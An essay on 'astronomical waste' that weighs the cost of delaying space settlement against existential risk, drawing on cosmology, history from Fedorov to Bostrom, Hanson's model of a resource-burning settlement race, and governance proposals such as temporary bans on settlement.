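# Astronomical waste and the choice between speed and safety in space settlement

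## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Astronomical waste is the value lost when space settlement is delayed and cosmic resources go unused in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He reasoned that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of other stars to support an enormous number of worthwhile lives, and that this energy is now going unused. Even on his most cautious assumptions, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay. Faster technological progress would reduce that loss, but it might also cause a catastrophe that prevents settlement altogether.

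How much does a year's delay in settling space cost? And how much added safety would be worth that cost?

### Stars, galaxies and the expansion of space

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Light takes eight minutes to reach Earth from the Sun, while light from Proxima Centauri, the next nearest star, takes 4.25 years. A jet airliner would need five million years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri, according to NASA's *Our Milky Way Galaxy*. Gravity gathers stars into galaxies. The Sun's galaxy, the Milky Way, probably contains 100 to 400 billion stars in a disc about 100,000 light-years across.

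Galaxies also form groups, which have up to about a hundred members, and clusters, which may have thousands. NASA's *Galaxy Basics* explains that gravity holds groups and clusters together, but not the still larger superclusters. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has a little over fifty members, including Andromeda. Because space is expanding, how much is lost by delaying settlement depends less on the size of these structures than on whether gravity binds them.

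The farther away a distant galaxy is, the faster it recedes. The cosmologist Tamara Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, writes this law as v = HD, where v is the speed, D the distance and H the rate of expansion. The galaxies recede because space itself is stretching, not because they are flying outwards from a centre. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares them to marks on a rubber band, which all move away from each other as the band stretches. Planets, galaxies, and groups and clusters of galaxies are bound by gravity, so they keep roughly their present size while the gaps between groups widen. The Local Group will therefore stay together while everything outside it drifts away.

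Gravity should slow the expansion of the universe, but in early 1998 two teams announced evidence of a repellent force, as Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) recounts. They had studied Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose peak brightness astronomers can correct to a nearly common standard. The dimness of a supernova shows how far away it is, and the stretching of its light shows how much space has expanded since it exploded. The distant supernovae were dimmer, and so farther away, than they would be if the expansion were slowing. Cosmologists call whatever is responsible dark energy. Davis notes that the discovery also resolved an old problem, because a universe whose expansion had only ever slowed would be 9 or 10 billion years old, younger than some of its stars.

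### Why some galaxies are out of reach for good

An ant walks along the rubber band at a steady pace. If the band grows by its original length every hour, the share of the band that the ant covers each hour falls to roughly 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of the first hour's share. The sum of these shares grows without limit, so the ant eventually reaches the far end. If the band instead doubles in length every hour, the share falls to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 of the first hour's share. The sum never passes twice the first hour's share, so there is a point on the band that the ant will never reach.

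Light is in the ant's position. On the standard model of cosmology, Ord writes, distances between groups will in the long run double every 12 billion years. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t, with today's scale as 1, and let c be the speed of light. The farthest galaxy that light leaving now can reach is at present at a distance of

D = c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future.

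If a(t) grows exponentially, the integral is finite. Ord gives its value as 16.5 billion light-years. He calls everything within that distance the affectable universe, the region that a light signal sent from Earth now could eventually reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the part of the universe observable today. Telescopes will keep receiving old light from many galaxies beyond the boundary, but nothing anyone does on Earth can affect those galaxies.

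A galaxy can recede faster than light and still be within reach, although people apparently often assume otherwise. Recession passes the speed of light at about 14.4 billion light-years, well inside the boundary of what we can reach. A signal sent today towards a galaxy 15 billion light-years away will still arrive, because the stretching of space carries the signal along as well.

The boundary of the affectable universe moves inward by about one light-year a year relative to the galaxies, and each year a few galaxies pass out of reach. The cosmic endowment is everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is smaller than the affectable universe because ships travel more slowly than light and much of the matter may be useless.

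### How secure the acceleration is

All this depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate, and some astronomers think the acceleration has already stopped. Son, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II*, argued that supernovae from younger stars are fainter even after the usual corrections. Distant supernovae, which telescopes show as they were billions of years ago, would tend to come from younger stars, so some of their dimness would be due to the stars' youth rather than their distance.

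Wiseman, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Still Accelerating*, replied that this analysis omits a standard correction for the mass of each supernova's host galaxy. With the correction, the trend with age falls to less than a quarter of its claimed size, and they can no longer distinguish it from zero. They also compared nearby supernovae in older and younger types of galaxy. The claimed trend predicts a brightness gap of 0.09 to 0.18 magnitudes (astronomers' unit of brightness), but they found a gap of about 0.04.

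The dispute has continued with *Still non-accelerating* (2026), a counter-rebuttal that accuses Wiseman and colleagues of serious methodological flaws. *Old Universe, Young SNe Ia* (2026) uses data from 6,983 host galaxies and finds an age bias of about zero, but it takes its figure for the effect of age from Wiseman and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent check. Wiseman and colleagues also mention in passing that the evidence for dark energy remains strong without the supernovae. This is probably the most important point, and acceleration still seems more likely.

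Whether dark energy will keep its present strength is less settled. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the full Dark Energy Survey with other data and found a 3.0 sigma departure from constant dark energy, which they describe as a weak preference for change. Chance alone would produce a departure that large about once in 370 tries. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, puts the preference below 3 sigma with two of three supernova samples.

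If dark energy is fading, the universe's expansion might one day reverse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fitted a simple model of this kind and obtained a 93.8% probability of eventual collapse. That figure assumes the model and its starting assumptions are correct, so it is not the overall probability that the universe will collapse. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), a magazine account of the same debate, calls collapse a remote possibility.

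The cosmology could change a great deal without making a year's delay a large loss. If the acceleration ended permanently, the boundary would disappear, and a year's delay would no longer put any galaxy permanently out of reach, though stars would still burn through their fuel in the meantime. A collapse would impose a deadline. If it came 20 billion years from now and a settled universe produced value evenly until then, a year's delay would lose one part in 20 billion of that value. That is a smaller fraction than the one part in 5 billion by which Ord estimates the affectable universe shrinks each year under the standard model.

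### The ethical terms

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth 0 has an expected value of 80.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives improves it. A happy life that never begins because settlement came late is therefore a loss. On the person-affecting view, only the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, and creating additional happy people does not count in itself. Someone who holds this view can still regret delay for the sake of people alive today who might otherwise have lived to enjoy the results.

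An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would qualify under the second part of this definition, even if everybody survived.

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away gets about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of the same benefit now. Bostrom's basic argument assumes no such discounting, though he thinks it could still hold with some.

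### The break-even risk reduction

Suppose a future in which settlement starts on time is worth V, civilisation has a probability p of surviving to reach it, and a catastrophe is worth zero. The expected value of going ahead now is then pV.

Waiting a year loses a fraction d of the future's value, which leaves (1 − d)V. Suppose, though, that people spend the year on precautions which raise the chance of survival from p to q. The expected value of waiting is q(1 − d)V, and waiting is better when

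q(1 − d) > p, or equivalently q/p > 1/(1 − d).

When d is small, 1/(1 − d) is almost exactly 1 + d. So delay is worthwhile when it raises the chance of survival by a proportion greater than d.

If d is one in a thousand and p is 80%, then q must exceed 0.8/0.999, or about 80.08%. The risk of catastrophe therefore has to fall from 20% to about 19.92%. This drop of 0.08 percentage points is the break-even risk reduction, the fall in catastrophe risk that would exactly make up for one year of delay. The value of one in a thousand was chosen for easy arithmetic. With Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion, the required fall is 0.000000016 percentage points.

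V cancels out of the inequality, so the trade-off between speed and safety is the same whether the future holds a trillion lives or 10³⁸, provided that delay loses the same fraction of the future's value in both cases. The size of the future does matter when comparing work on either speed or safety with work on something else, such as present-day poverty.

The delay that safety can justify is also limited. Removing the 20% risk multiplies the expected value by 1.25, and a delay that loses a fifth of the future's value cancels that gain. If each year of delay loses a thousandth of the remaining value, this takes about 223 years.

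The derivation leaves some things out, and they do not all push the same way:

- A year of waiting is also a year of exposure to every other danger. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of ending everything, the precautions have to gain about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.08.
- Some catastrophes may be worse than nothing. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the requirement falls to about 0.04 points.
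- Discounting raises d. At 1% a year, a future that arrives a year late is worth about 1% less for that reason alone, and the required rise in survival is about 0.8 points.

The person-affecting view raises d as well, by another route, since some of the people whose interests count will die during the year.

### Settling late and never settling

Writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for two different losses. One comes from settling space late, as starlight goes unused and galaxies move out of reach before anyone sets out. The other comes from never settling it, because humanity has died out or permanently lost the ability. Bostrom distinguishes the two. He compares the loss from delayed colonisation with the risk of never colonising at all, and concludes that safety outweighs speed.

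Later authors have used the phrase "astronomical waste" less carefully. The entry *Astronomical waste* on the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, collects examples. In one, the researcher Carl Shulman applies the phrase to an asteroid impact that wipes out humanity, which involves no delay. The entry suggests using "astronomical stakes" for this larger kind of loss and keeping "astronomical waste" for what is lost through delay.

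A galaxy that crosses the boundary next year counts as a loss from settling late, even though it is gone for ever and so in one sense falls under "never". Delay caused the loss, and the rest of the endowment remains available, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

The enormous figures for lives at stake describe everything humanity could lose, and a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of that. People who confuse the two may wrongly take the figures as a reason to hurry. According to a rough comparison on the EA Forum, over a single decade, delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth of it in expectation. On those figures, the expected loss from the risk is a million times the loss from delay.

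## Before 1998: The idea that humanity should fill the cosmos

People complained about unused sunlight more than a century before Bostrom did, and some of them already considered space settlement a duty. Few of them said that settling late would mean losing anything, and none of the writers below weighed that loss against the risk of never settling.

### Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky

The Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) believed that humanity's "common task" was to bring every dead person back to life by scientific means. In *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, the historian Asif Siddiqi (2016) explains that this required space travel because people would have to search the Moon, the planets and the stars for the scattered particles of the dead, and the resurrected generations would need somewhere to live. Fedorov considered this a duty of every human being. He also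 saw space as the answer to the economist Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outgrow its resources.

Fedorov's moral reason for settlement was very different from Bostrom's. In Fedorov's ideal world there would be no births, only the gradual return of people who had already lived. Because he did not call for creating additional happy lives, his reasoning is closer to the person-affecting view than to the total view. Delay would also cause no permanent loss, since a person resurrected a thousand years late would still be resurrected.

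The numbers came from Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher who worked out the basic mathematics of rocket flight. In *Dreams of Earth and Sky* (1895), which appears in English in the collection *The Call of the Cosmos*, he calculated that the Sun gives out more energy in one second than the food needed to feed two billion people for 25 million years. His figure was, if anything, too low, since at about 100 watts a person, one second of the Sun's output would feed them for 60 million years. He lamented that all this wealth "slips through our fingers". In a later essay he put the Sun's output at 2,200 million times what the Earth receives, and compared capturing it to gaining two billion new Earths.

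In *The Cosmic Philosophy*, written in 1935, Tsiolkovsky asked why the energy of countless suns would "go to waste". He thought a universe where this happened would be meaningless, and inferred that intelligent life must already fill it. Bostrom's argument also concerns wasted energy, but it requires the waste to be real and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

Tsiolkovsky's ethics are more disturbing to read today. He imagined advanced beings visiting worlds of primitive animals, destroying the animals as painlessly as possible and putting their own kind in their place. He decided that this was not cruel, because happy life would replace millions of years of suffering. In *Citizens of the Universe* he wanted perfect life to fill the world "as quickly as possible" and imperfect beings to stop reproducing. This eugenic proposal is the clearest early call for haste. Siddiqi also quotes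 a 1918 text in which Tsiolkovsky called for the extinction of what he considered the lowest human races.

### Stars as fuel

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), came much closer to Bostrom's picture. Even if people used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, he wrote, they would still be "wasting all but one two-billionths" of the Sun's energy. He proposed hollow globes ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids, each with perhaps twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. As the globes multiplied they would compete for sunlight and raw material, until some colony set out for another star. Eventually people would turn the stars themselves into efficient heat engines. He thought intelligent organisation could probably make the universe live millions of millions of times longer.

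Bernal presents space settlement mainly as a forecast and does not claim that people ought to pursue it. He opens the book by distinguishing the future that people desire from the future that will happen regardless. Although he gives numbers and uses the word "wasting", he does not urge people to settle space quickly.

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how astronomers could find aliens who were not sending messages. He noted that at 1% growth a year, population and industry would increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. A civilisation growing like that would soon need all the light of its star. Using as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years, it could take apart a planet the size of Jupiter and spread the material around its star in a shell two or three metres thick, at twice the Earth's distance from the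 Sun. The shell would have to give off its waste heat as infrared radiation, which astronomers could look for.

Dyson explicitly declined to predict that humans would build such a thing, and he gave no reason why anyone should. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he later called the idea "a little joke".

His figures nevertheless allow a rough estimate of how much value a delay would lose. Suppose that value is proportional to the energy people use, that they never leave the solar system, and that they reach full use of the Sun 3,000 years after they start. If they start a year late, they reach full use a year late and lose one year of the Sun's full output. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so the loss is about one part in 5 billion. This happens to match Ord's figure for the shrinking of the affectable universe, so the break-even risk reduction is again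 0.000000016 percentage points.

Tsiolkovsky's first readers would have calculated a larger break-even reduction. The narrator of *Dreams of Earth and Sky* reports that, according to the mathematicians of the day, the Sun would shine for only another dozen million years. A year's delay would then lose one part in 12 million, and the break-even reduction would be about 0.0000067 points, which is some 400 times higher but still tiny.

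### Settlement for the sake of the living

In *The Colonization of Space*, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) wanted to start settling space at once. He designed pairs of cylinders, about four miles wide and 16 miles long, that would rotate to simulate gravity. Most of the material would come from the Moon and the asteroids. He thought a smaller first colony could house 10,000 people by 1988, and that space had room for at least 20,000 times the world's population at the time. If the population doubled every 35 years, it would fill that room in a little over 500 years.

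O'Neill thought that delay would harm people who were already alive or soon would be. He promised them higher living standards, clean energy, more room and a less polluted Earth. He told Monte Davis of *OMNI* magazine in 1979 that his motives were "largely humanistic". The Club of Rome, a group that studied the limits of economic growth, had foreseen a more regulated life with less individual freedom, and O'Neill wanted to avoid that future. An article in *Space Solar Power Review* (1992) made a similar complaint, that two-thirds of humanity lived in poverty while enormous resources "lie idle in space". It treated the unused resources as an injustice to the poor and did not mention the unborn.

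This kind of argument holds only if there is no cheaper remedy on Earth, and there was one. O'Neill (1976) expected the colonists to support themselves by building satellites that would beam solar power to Earth. Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), judged that research on solar cells would have been a far better way to make solar power cheaper. Concern about population growth has also faded since the 1970s. Even if O'Neill was wrong about the urgency, this does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, because the loss it describes does not depend on the price of electricity.

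The astronomer Carl Sagan was more concerned with survival. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he argued that every lasting civilisation must become spacefaring to stay alive. In a 1983 essay on nuclear war, he had estimated that about 500 trillion people were still to come if the population held steady and humanity lasted ten million years. By that measure, he wrote, extinction was a million times worse than a war that killed "only" hundreds of millions. This reasoning anticipates the safety half of Bostrom's argument but does not depend on space settlement. Sagan also saw limits to where people should settle, writing in *Cosmos* (1980) that if Mars had even microbes, people should leave it to them.

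### Minds that run on machines

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed as a matter of physics that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. They called this the "final anthropic principle". They drew on Dyson's 1979 paper on endless life and treated minds as computations, so machines could run them. Tipler had earlier estimated that self-copying probes could spread through the galaxy in less than 300 million years.

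No observation supports the guarantee. If it were true, there would be little point in worrying about speed or safety, because intelligence would survive whatever anyone did. In the break-even formula, p would already be 100%, so no precaution could raise it.

The Extropians were a mostly American movement of the late 1980s and 1990s, centred on the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. One of More's principles was "Boundless Expansion", which included spreading into the universe and advancing without end. On the movement's mailing list, where Bostrom was a participant, members discussed copying minds into computers and building computers around stars. The principles included no estimate of what a late start would lose. Extropians who felt a need to hurry often did so because they hoped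 to live long enough to benefit.

### What Bostrom kept and what he dropped

Most of the physical picture in *Astronomical Waste* was therefore in place by the late 1990s. Bostrom treats stars as fuel, as Bernal and Dyson did, and counts the loss by the second, as Tsiolkovsky did. If people can run on computers, each star can support far more lives, but this assumption is not essential, because Bostrom's most cautious figure assumes ordinary biological people.

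Bostrom dropped the idea that humanity is destined to settle space. In his argument settlement can fail, which is why safety matters. He also dropped appeals to the glory of a nation or species, along with Tsiolkovsky's ranking of higher and lower beings. He valued worthwhile lives, no matter who lived them. His contribution was to weigh delay against the risk of failure.

Today's best-known advocates of settlement have kept more of the older arguments. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017) that a doomsday event will eventually come and that the alternative is to live on several planets. Sagan gave the same reason, but the political scientist Daniel Deudney has since argued that settlement would make catastrophe more likely. When SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI in February 2026, Musk described a plan for a million satellites carrying data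 centres as a first step towards using the Sun's full power, an idea closer to Dyson's than to Sagan's.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of the rocket company Blue Origin, openly bases his programme on O'Neill's ideas. In a 2019 presentation he showed O'Neill's habitats and spoke of a trillion people living in the solar system, with a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins among them. He described a choice between "stasis and rationing" and "dynamism and growth", much as O'Neill had forty years earlier. Neither man says in these statements how much risk would be worth taking to settle space sooner.

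### The charge of a shared ancestry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres regard much of this history as the record of a single ideological family. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, spells out as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world abruptly. Longtermists think that effects on the far future matter most.)

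Gebru and Torres write about the race to build artificial general intelligence. They trace the values behind it to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that the old racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among the people involved. They say that talk of "benefiting humanity" helps these people avoid accountability. According to the summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, they also claim that these people use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. If correct, that accusation would apply directly to uses of Bostrom's argument.

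The links among the Russian thinkers are weaker than popular histories suggest. Siddiqi found that the term "Russian cosmism" had circulated only since about 1970, and that later admirers assembled scattered thinkers into a tradition. Tsiolkovsky never used the word "cosmist" and mentioned Fedorov once in all his writings. In the manuscript he wrote only that he had noticed Fedorov in a library, which the published version changed to "met". The Soviet rocket pioneers praised Tsiolkovsky as a genius but left no sign of having read his philosophy. This does not refute Gebru and Torres, because the cosmism in their acronym is mainly a recent movement associated with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

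The later connections are better documented. A 1976 colony design was called the "Bernal Sphere", according to a book edited by Stewart Brand. According to a reader's review on Slashdot, O'Neill's early supporters included Dyson and the student Eric Drexler, whose later work on molecular machines the Extropians admired. Bostrom knew the Extropians directly.

People who know and read one another can still disagree widely. Bernal was a committed Marxist (McCray, *Worldly Devils*, 2015), while the Extropians mostly favoured free markets. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that the TESCREAL label lumps together very different thinkers and neglects a long left-wing tradition of futurism. Even Globaia, in a sympathetic guide to the TESCREAL paper, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the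 views it describes.

Even if this account of the argument's origins is accurate, it cannot show that the argument is unsound. Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes, but he was still right that the planets move in ellipses. An argument's origins do matter when the main reason to accept one of its premises is that it seems obvious. If people find it obvious that an empty galaxy is a loss because they have spent years in a movement that says so, their conviction is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

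The definition of existential risk might also contain an inherited ideal, because somebody has to decide what counts as humanity's "potential". Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and in half of those futures people live contentedly on Earth and never leave. Counting those contented futures as failures cuts the probability of success, p, from 80% to 40%. If a year's delay loses a thousandth of the future's value, the reduction in existential risk needed to justify that delay falls from 0.08 to 0.04 percentage points.

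The change in the number is less worrying than the change in what counts as safety work, which would now include persuading or forcing contented people to expand. Gebru and Torres have good reason to be suspicious here. A transhumanist might classify the Earthbound futures as failures out of attachment to an old ideal. Someone who accepts the total view would do much the same without that attachment, because those futures contain far fewer happy lives. That judgement has to be argued on its merits.

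## 1998 to 2026: What a race to settle space would do to its resources

Bernal expected his globes to compete for sunlight, but neither he nor the other early writers asked how competition would affect the resources themselves. The economist Robin Hanson addressed this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), five years before Bostrom's paper. He concluded that settlers racing for empty stars would use up whatever they could quickly turn into more starships. If so, early settlement could itself waste a great deal.

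### Hanson's model

Hanson imagines "seeds", which are ships or probes, landing at "oases" such as stars. Each seed grows into a colony, which then launches more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. He also assumes that technology has reached its limits, that colonists have different values and are free to act on them, and that the process has run long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

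Colonists choose how long to stay at an oasis, how far and how fast to send their seeds, and how heavily to armour them against dust. If a colony stays for a time s and its seeds then fly a distance x at speed v, the lineage advances at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v).

A shorter stay raises this speed, but the colony gathers fewer resources and can launch fewer seeds. Faster seeds require more resources, and more seeds are lost on longer flights.

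Let G be the number of seeds from one colony that survive to found new colonies. If G is below 1, the lineage dies out. If G is 2, the lineage doubles at every step, so some of its members could trade part of that growth for speed, by leaving a little earlier or flying a little farther, and still have descendants. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can repeat until G falls to 1. A colony at a stable frontier might therefore launch a million seeds and expect only one to found another colony, because its lineage has given up the rest of its growth to keep up with the frontier.

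Settlers still have reason to wait before leaving, because a short delay while a colony is growing fast lets it launch many more seeds. Hanson shows that if the danger per light-year is constant, frontier colonists launch only once growth has begun to slow. He suggests that any of our descendants who followed this strategy would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth had slowed here too.

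Hanson expects few inhabitants behind the frontier. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched".

### Two lineages on one line of stars

A simple example shows how wasteful settlers can win the race. There are 1,000 stars in a line, ten light-years apart, each with 100 units of resources. Resources not used for launches support worthwhile lives. A thrifty lineage uses 10 units at each star for launches, and a wasteful lineage uses 90.

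At moderate speeds, the energy a probe needs rises with the square of its speed, so tripling the speed takes about nine times the energy. Suppose one group of settlers saves energy by flying at 10% of the speed of light, while another uses more to fly at 30%. If stars are 10 light-years apart and both groups spend a century building up at each one before launching again, the first group needs 200 years per star and the second about 133. If both set out from the same place at the same time, the faster group reaches every star first.

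The spendthrifts leave 10 units at each star for living on, or 10,000 in all, while the thrifty would have left 90,000. The spendthrifts reach the end of the line about 67,000 years sooner. At Ord's rate of loss, one part in 5 billion a year, arriving that much earlier saves about one part in 75,000 of the total, but the extra launches use up eight-ninths of what the thrifty would have kept.

If a few lineages behave this way and the first to arrive at a star keeps it, those lineages will hold the frontier, even if nobody thinks the trade is a good one.

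### How much would actually burn

Hanson gives no figure for the share of resources that a race would destroy, and 90% may be far too high. A colony that uses all the starlight it can catch for a century consumes only about one part in 50 million of the energy that a star like the Sun will still emit. To use up most of a star, settlers would need some way to extract its energy quickly. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the research group Forethought says it is "pretty unclear" how much a free-for-all would waste. It thinks that in the worst case the waste could destroy much of the possible value and favour settlers who want only to acquire and consume.

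The slow-to-use resources that the first wave leaves behind are wasted only if nobody comes back for them. Hanson admits that slower waves of settlers with different preferences might follow the first, and calls this perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would still cover about half the volume. Where such settlers did arrive, they would find the star still there, though the first wave would have used up the resources that were quick to exploit.

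The length of each journey matters too. Hanson's settlers travel in short hops, so selection acts over many generations. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that if settlers can send probes directly over very long distances, there are few generations, and the competitive pressure might lead to different strategies. The outcome would then depend much more on what the first launchers decide, and they might still be close enough together to agree.

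Hanson did not think it inevitable that settlers would burn through the resources of space. In an email discussion in March 1998, he said that property rights, if they had any effect, would slow the wave of settlement. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". Partial coordination might help less. When the programmer Wei Dai suggested that rival regions would need to race only at their borders, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long.

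### Why each rival would hurry

Selection can favour waste even when nobody benefits from it. Deliberate, well-informed rivals can get to much the same place, though by smaller steps.

If two equal rivals on the same line of stars each spend 10 units per star, they arrive together, split the stars evenly and keep 45,000 units each. Neither would want to jump straight to 90, because that would win all the stars but leave only 10,000 units. But a rival who spends 11 arrives slightly earlier everywhere, wins all the stars and keeps 89,000. The other can reply with 12, and so on. Each step benefits whoever takes it until both are spending about 98 units per star and keeping 1,000 each instead of 45,000.

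The example assumes that the slightest advantage in speed wins every star. Accidents and uncertainty would make that advantage less decisive, and unequal rivals may not race at all. According to *Space races*, if two groups can see each other's resources, the one with more completely pre-empts the other. The weaker group then has little reason to burn its resources, but it has a strong reason to become the stronger one beforehand, which moves the competition to an earlier stage.

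Competing settlers would still have a reason to go faster even when their probes were already close to the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe at 99.9% of light speed crosses a billion light-years about 9 million years sooner than one at 99%, but needs about three and a half times the energy. This shortens the journey by less than 1%, a small gain for civilisation as a whole, but it could decide which settler owns a particular galaxy.

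The break-even risk reduction therefore depends on who waits. If everyone waits a year, it is still 0.000000016 percentage points, given an 80% chance of survival. But suppose one rival waits alone and loses 1% of the resources it would otherwise have had. If it values only what it controls, risk must fall by about 0.81 percentage points for it to break even, about 50 million times as much. If it would lose everything by waiting, no gain in safety would be enough.

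Much depends on the assumption that a side "values only what it controls". On the total view, a galaxy that a rival fills with happy people is not lost. Someone who cares impartially about the future should count only the difference in value between what the two sides would do with that galaxy. Haste is easiest to justify for people who are convinced that their rivals' future would be worthless, but rivals are not usually the best judges of each other's futures.

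Racing could also lower the chance of survival. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that competition over space, or even ambiguity about liability, could make war between great powers more likely or lead to an arms race in anti-satellite weapons.

### The race nearer home

Forethought has recently taken this worry seriously because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might make space settlement possible soon after it arrives, rather than thousands of years later. The first resources to be taken would be those of the solar system, including the sunlight that misses the Earth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if the leading country in AI took them.

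A leading country could make its advantage permanent even if it claimed space resources only in proportion to its output. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is temporarily ahead. Without expansion into space, it would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. But if it claims 90% of space resources while it is still ahead, it can keep its 90% share of output for good. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could seize more than 90% of the solar system. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an EA Forum post, suggested that growth on Earth might produce a decisive winner before anyone needed to go to space.

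A first mover might also try to stop others from following by filling Earth orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that only about one launch in two million would currently suffer a mission-ending collision on its way out. Even after a severe accidental cascade of collisions, the cost per successful launch might rise by only about 28%, because a departing rocket crosses the dangerous zone in minutes. The remaining worry is that an actor who already has a self-sustaining base beyond Earth could deliberately launch huge quantities of fine debris, but shielding would probably make even that blockade difficult to maintain.

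Governments may already be competing for position. Francois and Polanco (2026), in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, ask why states subsidise research that makes their companies more capable of conflict in space, even though international law holds the states liable for the damage. In their model, a government whose firms could do more harm can push for a more favourable treaty outlawing such conflict, so the expectation of a treaty can encourage some of the behaviour it is meant to stop.

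### Proposals to delay or share out settlement

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests advocating "an explicit temporary ban on settlement or acquisition" of resources beyond Earth. A ban could prevent a wasteful race and allow time to decide how to divide space. The first division could last indefinitely, because star systems may be easy to defend. An attacker has to cross enormous distances, and the defender can put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants.

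If everyone obeyed a ban that delayed settlement by 20 years, the delay would lose about one part in 250 million of the future's value at Ord's rate. Suppose that an unrestrained race would waste half of the future's value. The ban would then be worth the delay if it raised the chance of preventing the race by just one in 100 million, even if it did not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all.

A ban that only careful people obeyed would be much worse, because it would leave space to the careless. Partly for this reason, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also considers weaker measures. Restrictions could take effect only once AI had begun rapidly improving itself, or once the space economy reached 1% the size of Earth's. Major laws could expire after, say, 20 years unless legislators renewed them. The essay presents these as ideas for further research and says that many of its suggestions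 will probably turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

Another approach is to agree on shares before anyone sets out. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, a supplement on space suggests releasing 10% of cosmic resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium "and so on". The early delays would lose almost nothing. But if nobody could use a share before its release and each wait were ten times the last, the final tenth would be unavailable for ten billion years, and much of it would have drifted out of reach by then.

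The critique objects mainly to letting people sell their shares. It compares this with Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received vouchers, mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few. It proposes prohibiting such sales, or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations could correct mistakes. It also argues that people who expect today's wealth to determine who owns the galaxies will take what they can now and resist safety measures that delay their gains. If so, people would have a private incentive to hurry now, long before anyone could launch a probe.

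All these schemes assume that property rights would still matter after superintelligence. *On owning galaxies*, another LessWrong post, argues that this assumption is a failure of imagination. One reply concedes that nobody would own anything under a misaligned AI, but argues that property rights survive in one of many possible scenarios. This seems reasonable, since people can plan for a scenario without thinking it the most likely.

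### Who would enforce the rules

In Hanson's model, settlers who break a ban gain a head start that is very hard to reverse. The frontier already moves at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Police who set out only once the ban was broken would probably be too late.

As a remedy, Forethought proposes that every probe capable of starting a race carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short list of rules in the new colony and stop further probes from leaving without a copy of the AI. The rules could include limits on burning resources for speed. Forethought adds that slow probes without self-replicating technology would not need a nightwatchman, but that the system must be in place before the first dangerous probe departs.

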